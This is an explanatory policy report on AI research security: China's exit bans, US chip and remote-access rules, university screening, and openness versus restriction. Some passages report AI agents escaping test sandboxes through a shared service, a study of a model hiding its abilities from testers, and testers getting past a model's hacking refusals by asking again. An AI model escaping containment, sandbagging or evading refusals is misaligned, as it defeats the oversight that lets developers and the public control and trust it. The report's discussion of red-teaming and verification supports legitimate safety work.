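Manus makes AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began to examine whether the sale complied with the country's rules on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment.

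In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* relays a Financial Times account, based on three unnamed people, that officials questioned the two men about investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country. They faced no charges. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* notes that they could still travel within China and that Reuters could not immediately verify the account.

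Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. In August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) cited another Financial Times report that China planned to lift the travel ban once the purchase was undone. By 8 October, Xiao was free to leave and Manus had raised more than $500 million, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The headline does not mention Ji.

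This sequence suggests that the exit bar gave Beijing leverage over the sale as well as keeping know-how at home. Officials may have wanted the founders available for questioning, a common reason for an exit bar during an investigation. But the reported plan was to let them leave when Meta gave up the company, even though they would still have all their technical knowledge.

### What the published law allows

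Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841 on 22 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *中华人民共和国国务院令 第841号* (2026). Under a paragraph in Article 4, the only one that deals directly with technology, the commerce ministry and other central government departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

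The exit ban for technology breaches has no time limit, although the order sets a range of six months to three years for two other kinds of exit ban, including one for people who harmed national security through crimes abroad. Officials must normally give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies. They can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher could first learn of her ban at the airport.

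Journalists and the Chinese government disagree about how far the rule goes. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes it as barring citizens whom officials consider a potential threat to technology security. In the state-owned Global Times, *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) says officials can apply it only when there is both a breach of the rules and a danger to security. China's immigration agency told the newspaper that normal business and study trips would not be affected. In an earlier question-and-answer session, officials from three Chinese agencies said the rule was aimed at people who leave China and then illegally transfer technology.

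The order's wording supports the government on this point, and Reuters' summary leaves out the need for a breach. But the second condition offers less protection than it seems to, because an older exit law already lets officials stop any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests", even where they can't show a breach. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, thinks Article 4 gives China a clear legal basis for the kind of bar it had imposed on the Manus founders. The order's wording makes that doubtful, because in March officials were still investigating whether anyone had broken a rule.

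Human Rights Watch also overstates parts of the order. It reads Article 5 as a power to stop foreigners on sanctions lists from leaving, but the Chinese text lets officials refuse them visas or entry. It also criticises the power to "dissuade" citizens from visiting high-risk countries. In the text, that power applies to places with the highest risk rating or a surge of serious attacks, and the listed risks are ones such as war and disease, not the loss of technology. Its criticisms of secret bans and vague security grounds are much better founded.

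The order doesn't require AI researchers or their relatives to ask permission before a trip. Bloomberg reports a separate system of approvals, but neither of its articles cites a published rule for it. An engineer who wants to comply can read Article 4, but she can't look up the criteria for the approval list.

Under the order, anyone who writes an invitation for a traveller, including one to a conference, is responsible for its accuracy and must help officials check it. A person who issues a false invitation can be fined 5,000 to 10,000 yuan, and an organisation 10,000 to 50,000. An honest organiser faces little risk, but should describe the event and the speaker's role precisely.

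Article 4 may also soon cover more AI work. In October, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would restrict the core technology, including weights and source code, of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. The controls would not cover open-source technology or research already in the public domain.

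China already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, although comments on the draft stayed open until 15 November, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the triggers for registration, which include selling the technology abroad, licensing it, and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. Conference talks aren't on the list, but the ministry can add more triggers. If a company failed to register, officials might treat that as a breach under Article 4 and stop the responsible employee from travelling.

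### Restricting the data or the person

An employer that lends a researcher a clean laptop is trying to let her travel without taking secrets with her, while a state that refuses her permission to leave keeps both her and the secrets at home. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* draws a similar contrast between US export rules, which mainly regulate transfers of technology, and Article 4, which lets officials restrict a person's departure.

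Device rules work well for weights, test sets and credentials, because an attacker can't take files that aren't on the device. They do little to protect know-how, because a researcher who remembers why a training run failed can explain it in conversation, and no laptop inspection would detect that. Keeping researchers at home prevents such conversations abroad, protects them from arrest there, and makes it harder for foreign companies to hire them away. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China's wish to keep its talent was unsurprising, given US salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

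But an exit ban doesn't stop a determined leaker. A researcher can send a training method in a message from home, and Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files to his own cloud account from inside the company's network. The ban therefore mainly helps the state prevent emigration, detention abroad and careless talk in person.

A researcher can escape her employer's travel policy by resigning, though her duty of confidentiality continues. But someone on China's list may still need permission to travel after changing jobs, because officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country. A company that holds an employee's passport for the government also helps restrict that person's travel. The Next Web calls this an informal exit ban with no judicial review.

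International standards give a way to judge such limits. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. The UN Human Rights Committee says a government may limit that right only by law and only where necessary for aims such as national security, and it must choose the least intrusive measure that works. The committee interprets a treaty that China has signed but never ratified, so its view doesn't bind China.

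By that standard, the unpublished approvals are harder to defend than Article 4, since people can't find out what the rule is. Including spouses and children is even harder to justify. They may know nothing about the technology, so the most likely purpose is to make sure a travelling executive has a reason to come back. This is an inference, since Bloomberg's sources mention only the wider aim of keeping know-how in the country. Article 4 at least requires a breach by the person it restricts, but it has no time limit and allows secret bans. A government that wanted the least intrusive option would first have to show why rules on data and devices weren't enough.

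Global Times replies that other countries also restrict travel. Australia can cancel a passport if officials reasonably suspect that its holder would endanger security, and the US can refuse one to a person whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. These are fair comparisons with Article 4, but they don't support an approval list that covers people because their work is valuable, even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

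An employer's rules can also be unfair to staff with family in a country the company classes as high-risk. These staff bear most of the burden, because they have to report ordinary visits and may lose access to their work each time. The company can reduce the unfairness by applying the same device rules to everyone who visits the country, whatever their nationality, and by restoring access quickly.

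There is little evidence about the effects. Bloomberg expects the approvals to make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff, and thinks ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough for the list. It gives no figures for either effect. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but that decline began long before the controls. Xiao's new funding shows that investors would still back a founder who had recently been unable to leave. This is some evidence against a severe effect on business, but it says little about the effect on engineers.

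Conference attendance would be easier to measure. Researchers could compare how often authors from Chinese companies presented in person abroad before and after May 2026, with authors from Chinese universities as a rough control group. They would need to account for visa refusals, which also keep Chinese researchers away from conferences in the United States, and for the older travel restrictions on prominent academics.

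## Who may use shared computing power and join projects across borders?

A researcher who can't travel can still join a project abroad by logging in to a shared computer. Few universities own enough chips to study large models, so governments in the United States, Britain and the EU pay for machines that researchers can apply to use. Eligibility for these programmes depends mostly on where a researcher works. Export law also takes her citizenship into account, so she may be granted time on a public machine and still need a licence to open a colleague's file on it.

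### Getting time on a public AI computer

The American programme is the NAIRR Pilot, a trial version of a National AI Research Resource. Everyone on a project must be affiliated with an eligible organisation located in the United States, but only a few of the machines are restricted to US citizens. A Chinese doctoral student at a university in Ohio can therefore use most of the machines, while an American who works only for Oxford can't. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits, government agencies and laboratories, and start-ups or small businesses with federal grants as eligible to apply.

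Applicants must use an institutional email address, which confirms their employer but little else about them. Each machine's owner can set stricter rules.

Applicants also have to justify the computing time they request. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit, but applicants with a good project who request more time than a machine has available may get part of it or time on another machine.

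Supervision is light. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* asked for two-paragraph updates after one month and three months, then a final report. The programme also published each lead researcher's name and project abstract. Projects lasted six months in 2024 and can now last twelve. ACCESS, which allocates time on US academic computers, expects the lead researcher to know what collaborators are doing and how much computing time the project has used. These checks would be more likely to reveal an idle project than a dishonest one. If a student secretly trained a different model, the main sign would be heavy computer use, which is normal for AI research.

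The NAIRR Pilot encourages users to make their research products open, which is nearly the opposite of an egress limit. This policy suits a team studying a model with public weights, but not an evaluator who has an unreleased model or a working cyberattack. The pilot's original plan included a separate strand, NAIRR Secure, for research that needs more privacy and security.

Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI computer in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Its calls for applications have targeted researchers in UK organisations, and some have been open to small companies. A 2021 EU regulation opens the EU's share of time on the EuroHPC supercomputers to users based in member states or in countries associated with certain EU programmes. Scientific projects go through technical and expert review, and start-ups can apply through a faster industrial route. Both programmes change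 their terms from call to call.

A foreign partner who doesn't qualify can still contribute by writing code for an eligible colleague to run. The colleague then has to check the partner's code and decide which results he may send back.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since October 2022, US companies have typically needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still remotely use the same chips located in other countries. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) calls this a loophole. The US Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that it released on 16 November and that took effect three days later.

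The rule doesn't define "remote access". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the term generally means using chips in someone else's data centre, typically by renting them, without receiving any hardware, software or technology.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of the chips' combined speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 units each.

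For a German university or company that uses such chips, the rule would probably work like this:

| Who uses the chips | Aggregate TPP | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company uses 100 | 1.6 million | Not under the new threshold |
| A Chinese company uses 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |
| A Chinese company uses 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Three unrelated Chinese companies use 300 each | 4.8 million each, 14.4 million together | Unclear |
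| A German company uses 1,000 to train a model for a Chinese company | 16 million | Yes |
| A Chinese citizen employed by the university uses 1,000 for its own research | 16 million | Not because of her citizenship |

The three-company case is unclear because the rule is ambiguous about whether to add up access for separate customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Two sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

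The rule is also ambiguous about universities. Its summary refers to "companies", but its background section refers to "an entity", which could include a Chinese university. A laboratory with such a partner would be wise to assume that the rule covers the university.

Whoever supplies or holds the hardware must apply for the licence, rather than the researcher who logs in, and this applies even if the holder had no part in importing it. If the German university bought its chips lawfully and later gave a Chinese company access to 800 of them, the rule would treat the change of use as a transfer, although no machine had moved. A cluster in Ohio seems to fall outside this control, because the rule covers exports from the United States and transfers within other countries.

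A joint evaluation with a Chinese institute is unlikely to reach the 750-chip threshold, but a joint training project might. A 1-terabyte model could run on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, about 2% of the threshold. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled weights, would take 750 chips more than four years, even if each chip performed a million billion operations a second without a break.

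TPP also measures speed, not total use. On a literal reading, a partner who used 800 chips for an hour would exceed the threshold, while one who used 100 chips for a year would not, despite getting more than a thousand times as much computing.

Some smaller arrangements may already need a licence under an older rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's claim that this rule has always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese entity. The bureau's example is a Chinese entity that is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. A Chinese partner using 40 of a joint laboratory's 64 chips would be over half, at 62.5%. The bureau advises anyone in violation to report themselves, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements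 contestable.

A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them. Applying by then isn't enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The rule may also affect laboratories with no Chinese partner. Chip suppliers have to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, and if a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use. A university may therefore have to disclose its partners before it can buy a server. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. WilmerHale notes one exception to the data-centre control, for systems that only recommend products or content, but it wouldn't help a research project.

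The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The rule conflicts with the bureau's older advice on cloud services, and Congress hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau had supported. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the bureau has authority for the whole rule. A court might accept the bureau's power over exported chips but not over a foreign company's service.

The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on weights. The government can still restrict particular models by letter, as it did with Anthropic, but companies no longer have to wonder whether officials will start enforcing the old control.

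### How universities screen people, partners and topics

The remote-access rule depends on where a company is headquartered. Research-security rules, which are meant to stop foreign states from exploiting universities, may depend on the researcher, her institution, her topic or a combination of these.

| Place | Main measures | What they screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Disclosure of foreign posts and funding, limits on foreign talent programmes, visa restrictions | Mainly the person, through her institutional ties |
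| United Kingdom | Security clearance before some study and research visas | The person and the topic |
| Canada | Lists of sensitive topics and foreign institutions | The institution and the topic together |
| European Union | Advice on risk review, limits on entry to some EU-funded projects | The whole project under the advice, the institution under the funding limits |

In the United States, a presidential memorandum from January 2021 directed funding agencies to require researchers to disclose foreign appointments and support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research. Universities must also report large foreign gifts and contracts. Disclosure lets a funder ask about conflicts of interest and gives it grounds to act against someone who hid a foreign tie, but it doesn't itself forbid such ties.

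American visa policy is stricter. A 2020 proclamation restricts entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's policy of adapting civilian technology for its military. The United States could therefore refuse a Chinese student a visa because of where she studied before.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign students and researchers to get a certificate before they apply for a visa to work on sensitive subjects, including AI. Citizens of some countries, such as the United States, Japan and EU members, are exempt. The certificate covers a particular course or project, so a researcher who changes topic may need another one. Britain's guidance on choosing research partners is mostly advisory, so universities decide whether a partnership is too risky.

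Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern took effect for grant applications in 2024. It lists research areas, including AI, and foreign institutions with military or state-security links. The main federal funders refuse to fund a project if it aims to advance a listed research area and anyone working on it is currently affiliated with a listed institution or receives support from one. A Canadian professor could get a federal grant to study bird migration with a colleague from a listed Chinese university, or to study AI with a colleague from an unlisted one, but not to study AI with the colleague from the listed university.

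Such a list is easy to check, and it doesn't treat every Chinese researcher as a risk. But it applies equally to a military engineer and a philosopher at the same university. It also misses a researcher at an unlisted university who is under pressure to share information.

The EU's Council adopted a recommendation on research security in May 2024. Under it, governments and institutions should weigh the partner, the topic and the circumstances of a collaboration without singling out a country. Because the recommendation isn't binding, two universities in different member states could assess the same partnership and reach opposite decisions. EU research funding has firmer limits. The European Commission can close particular funding calls to organisations from outside the bloc to protect the EU's security or strategic interests.

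These differences matter to a Chinese citizen who has just finished a doctorate at a university with military links and wants to study the inner workings of AI models. The United States might refuse her a visa because of that university. Britain would check her and her project first. Canada's funding policy would no longer count against her once she had cut her ties to a listed university, though she would still need a visa. In the EU, the decision would depend on the country and the host.

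### What national AI institutes share when they test together

Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. The network's first joint exercises were mostly about methods. American, British and Singaporean specialists led a test of Meta's Llama 3.1, and a later exercise compared the safeguards of two other models in ten languages. The weights of all three models were public, so the institutes could exchange prompts and scores without sharing access to a secret model.

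Comparing methods is useful because small differences in set-up can change a result. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will report 10%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 65%. Two governments might think they had found different levels of danger when they had run almost the same test.

Besides translation, the multilingual exercise required testers to judge whether a refusal in Kiswahili or Telugu was clear, and whether an AI model's grades matched those of people who spoke the language. An institute that works mainly in English would struggle to do that alone.

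Membership of the network doesn't entitle an institute to access unreleased models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published some of their findings, but the developers gave them access under separate arrangements.

### Safety research between rivals

Cooperation between allies depends partly on trust that rivals don't have. The 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Ben Bucknall and co-authors argues that the risk of rivals working together depends on the kind of research. Joint research might advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

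Verification means checking a claim about an AI system without trusting whoever makes the claim. A government might want proof, for instance, that a foreign data centre isn't training a model above an agreed size. Both sides have to trust the tool that provides the proof, so each has a reason to help design it and to look for faults in the other's work. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for whom to call when an AI agent escapes from a test.

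Asking the same questions about other kinds of work gives a rough ranking, from least revealing to most:

| Kind of work | What a partner could learn | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on definitions | How the other side describes a risk | Very little |
| Planning for incidents | Contacts, reporting thresholds, some past failures | A partner exploits a weakness nobody has fixed |
| Designing verification tools | How the tools work and where they fail | A partner learns to evade them |
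| Comparing tests on models with public weights | Set-ups, scoring rules, some questions | A developer trains its model to pass |
| Studying safety training and model internals | Techniques that may also improve a model | A rival gains ability as well as safety |
| Sharing tests for weapons or hacking | Dangerous questions and sometimes answers | The test becomes a guide |
| Testing unreleased models together | What the other side's best models can do and how to get past their safeguards | Distillation, misuse, loss of a lead |

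The order could change with the details. A verification tool that exposes a data centre's layout would reveal more than a published paper on model internals does.

The incidents of summer 2026 show how much rivals could share from the top of this list. A Chinese laboratory could check its own sandboxes for the kind of shared service through which OpenAI's agents escaped, without seeing any of OpenAI's weights, prompts or transcripts. The United States would benefit too, because an agent that escaped in Shanghai could attack a company in New York.

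Safety training methods are harder to share. Training models on human feedback helps them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it has also made chatbots much better products. People who think the main danger is a rival's progress would keep such a method secret, while people who worry more about accidents would want every developer to have it, including the rival. Better information security wouldn't settle their disagreement about which danger is greater.

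For now, it is much more realistic for rivals to exchange incident lessons and test methods than to test each other's unreleased models. They could in theory run such tests inside a secure enclave that released only a score, but the score would show who was ahead. China also has little reason to trust an American chip maker with its best model.

### China's talks on limiting foreign access

China may also restrict what foreign researchers can use. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes talks between officials, led by the commerce ministry, and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two people familiar with the discussions said the limits could apply to more open models as well as closed ones.

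One of the sources said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. None of this was settled. The limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear whether or when they would take effect. The ministry, the state planning agency and the three companies didn't respond to Reuters.

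In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts suggested that developers of basic open-source tools file a simple notice, that more advanced technology go through a security review, and that the most sensitive frontier models stay unpublished or be used only within China. The draft export controls from October are narrower. They exempt open-source technology, so they wouldn't by themselves stop a company from publishing new weights.

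Safety researchers abroad would lose more from a limit on published weights than from a limit on chatbots. They can query many other chatbots, but most of the deepest published experiments use public weights. Copies researchers have already downloaded would keep working but would become less useful for judging what the newest Chinese models can do.

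## Do the restrictions respect open research and academic freedom?

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose their questions, teach and publish without punishment for their conclusions. The standard American definition, from a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors, entitles academics to full freedom to research and publish their results, provided they also do the rest of their jobs. A 1997 UNESCO recommendation adds the freedom to criticise their own institutions. Both texts mainly protect academics from employers and governments, and neither gives them the right to use a private company's equipment.

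Open science is a broader norm about sharing results. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on Open Science calls for scientific knowledge to be as open as possible. It allows limits for reasons such as national security, privacy and intellectual property, if they are proportionate and justified.

AI researchers have struggled to write one rule that covers both openness and safety. Whittlestone (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, points to two principles in the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical guidelines for AI. One is that AI research should stay "open and accessible to all". The other is that restricting publication is prudent when misuse would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable. Taken literally, the second wouldn't cover a small chance of a pandemic, the kind of risk that worries many supporters of restrictions.

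### Directive 189 and the fundamental research exclusion

The US government faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, officials used export-control rules and an atomic energy law to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, according to Physics Today. Several professional societies protested. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

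President Reagan's government responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded work at a university or laboratory, the funding agency has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

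The directive therefore discourages agencies from creating a half-secret category for university research. But agencies can review ongoing research for possible classification, which Physics Today called a loophole, and statutes override the directive. It also covers only federally funded research, so it doesn't apply to a company that tests its own model with its own money.

The fundamental research exclusion applies the same idea to export control. Under the Export Administration Regulations, technology or software that results from fundamental research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not controlled material supplied for it.

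Suppose a university team studies whether a closed model hides its abilities from testers. The team can discuss its findings with colleagues from any country because it plans to publish them. The exclusion doesn't cover the model's weights, which the team used as an input and the company doesn't plan to publish. The weights don't automatically need a licence, since the United States no longer has a general control on weights. But if the government restricted this model by letter, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, the team's plan to publish its paper wouldn't entitle a foreign student to handle the weights.

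The contract with the developer can also affect the exclusion:

| What the contract allows | Is the team's research still exempt? |
|---|---|
| The team publishes whatever it finds | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| The developer checks the draft only for secrets it supplied, or briefly delays publication to file a patent | Normally yes |
| The developer can block any result it dislikes | Probably not, for the results it can block |

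A university that accepts a broad right of veto may therefore give up legal protection as well as independence. American universities have long defended the exclusion for this reason. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, called on the government to reaffirm Directive 189. The Defense Department has since told its agencies that the results of fundamental research should be unrestricted, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

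### The case for openness

Openness lets other people check a result. Suppose a paper reports that a model complies with 12% of harmful requests, and a second team measures 5% a year later. If both teams used the same downloaded weights, somebody made a mistake or the methods differed. If they used a company's online service, the company may have changed the model. The company could reduce this problem by keeping old versions available to researchers, which wouldn't require publishing the weights.

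Outside critics also find things that company staff miss. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released models, including safeguards that failed in less widely used languages and ways to remove safeguards through companies' own fine-tuning services. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that open research gives outsiders some view of what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold the laboratories to account. Vetted evaluators are a small group whom the companies mostly choose, and they may share the companies' blind spots. This weakens the argument, available to defenders of restrictions, that a few vetted evaluators could do this work instead.

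The third argument is that if only a few companies and one government can use the best models, they also have the power to decide who else benefits. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. It argues that such orders push other countries towards Chinese models with public weights.

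But publishing weights doesn't spread this power evenly. Using a large model requires expensive chips, so a well-funded criminal group may get more out of the weights than a university in a poor country. The argument from power supports broadening supervised access more strongly than it supports publishing everything.

### The case for restriction

A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot undo a leak or a release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse.

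Supporters of openness reply that this is true of every publication, including a chemistry textbook, so a specific danger must also justify the restriction. Delay can also do permanent harm if researchers find a flaw only after criminals have used it.

A copied model also keeps its dangerous abilities, and its refusals may do little to prevent misuse. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

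Open access gives defenders the same abilities as attackers, and defenders may be able to fix software flaws before anyone exploits them. This argument is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that restriction concentrates power and that wide access may speed up countermeasures, but argues that openness may favour the attacker for some biological risks. As a compromise, it proposes letting trusted institutions work with sensitive systems through monitored interfaces, with identity checks and audits.

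The last argument is that a model is a private company's property. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Weights meet the first condition, because copying a file doesn't use it up, but they fail the second as long as the company keeps them secret. So a researcher isn't entitled to a copy just because her purpose is valuable.

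Owning a model doesn't settle whether outsiders may inspect it. Aircraft makers own their designs, but regulators still examine them because passengers bear the risk. Inspection doesn't require making the design public. A company is entitled to keep weights secret for profit, but that isn't evidence that secrecy makes the public safer.

### What happened when the US investigated its scientists

The best evidence on how security measures affect researchers comes from outside AI. In 2018, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese espionage. It led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Some prosecutions failed, including that of the MIT professor Gang Chen. The department announced the end of the programme in February 2022.

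*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports an online survey of US-based scientists of Chinese origin, run from December 2021 to March 2022 as the programme was ending. It found that fear and a sense of being unwelcome made scientists more likely to consider leaving the country. Junior academics and holders of federal grants were especially likely to consider it. The organisers ran the survey for an Asian American scholars' group and used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. They acknowledge that both main sources of bias probably exaggerated the programme's effect. They also note that few Chinese American scientists had returned to China, relative to their total number.

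Publication records show what scientists did, rather than what they thought of doing. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, studied more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. It examined a related set of investigations, in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, pursued grant holders over unreported foreign ties.

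The study compared scientists who had worked with partners in China to those whose partners were in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when citations are taken into account. The decline was sharper in fields with more NIH money and more US–China collaboration, which makes the investigations a more likely cause.

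Something else could have affected the two groups differently, such as the pandemic, which cut travel to China for longer than to many other countries. But the pandemic probably isn't the whole explanation. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that both countries published less than the rest of the world in the affected fields in 2019, before the pandemic, as well as in 2020.

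Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom reported harm to their research. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, according to the published version of the study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. Many were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, so the investigations also affected scientists who had not lost funding. *Pandora's Box* reports that the NIH's director later acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

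Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend US programmes, according to another study covered in Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds*.

*Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence about one cause. In this experiment, policymakers and scientists in the United States reviewed research proposals that were identical except that a key partner was in either China or Germany. Both groups gave the proposals with a Chinese partner less support and attached conditions to them more often. The pattern held across scientific fields and among Asian scientists. However, the experiment measured stated support, and people may decide differently when they award real money.

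These studies measure only the harm the investigations did. None estimates how many thefts the investigations prevented, so the studies can't show whether the benefits outweighed the harm. Most of the scientists in the publication study also worked in medicine and biology. In AI, American researchers have worked with colleagues in China more than with those in any other country since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). But there might have been even more joint work without the investigations.

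### How company terms affect independent testers

An AI researcher with no special access still has to accept a company's terms of service, which often forbid the tests she wants to run. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make malware, she has to ask it for that help, which may break the company's usage policy. The company can then close her account, and she may lose a tool she needs for other projects.

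Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies in early 2024 and knew of four that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. A suspension can cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees. The review found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

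The paper's account of deterrence is less solid, because it comes from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. Some reported that researchers chose safer topics or shared their findings only with friends. Longpre and colleagues admit that the sample leaves out anyone who gave up before starting, so the account may understate deterrence. It may also exaggerate the problem, because people who campaign for better access may be more likely than others to remember being refused it.

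The rules remained hard to follow after that review. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Anthropic's were the most detailed, Google's were scattered across several documents, and DeepSeek's were short and vague. It may therefore be unclear whether one company allows a study that another clearly permits. The comparison does not show how many studies the terms stopped.

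Technical barriers add to the legal ones. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) reports that health chatbots are hard to test as patients use them, because companies limit how fast a visitor can ask questions and block automated browsers. Researchers can use the companies' programming interfaces instead, but these may leave out the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or its extra safety filters, so a researcher who follows all the rules could still test something different from what patients use.

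This table separates what researchers have measured from what they expect:

| Claim | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations made scientists of Chinese origin consider leaving the US | A survey of volunteers | Measured, probably exaggerated |
| Investigations reduced the output of scientists with partners in China | Records of more than 113,000 scientists | Measured, mostly outside AI |
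| A partner in China reduces support for a proposal | An experiment with matched proposals | Measured, but with no real money at stake |
| Companies suspend good-faith testers | Known cases at four companies | Documented, with no estimate of how often |
| Fear of suspension stops people from testing or publishing | Conversations among researchers | Mostly predicted |
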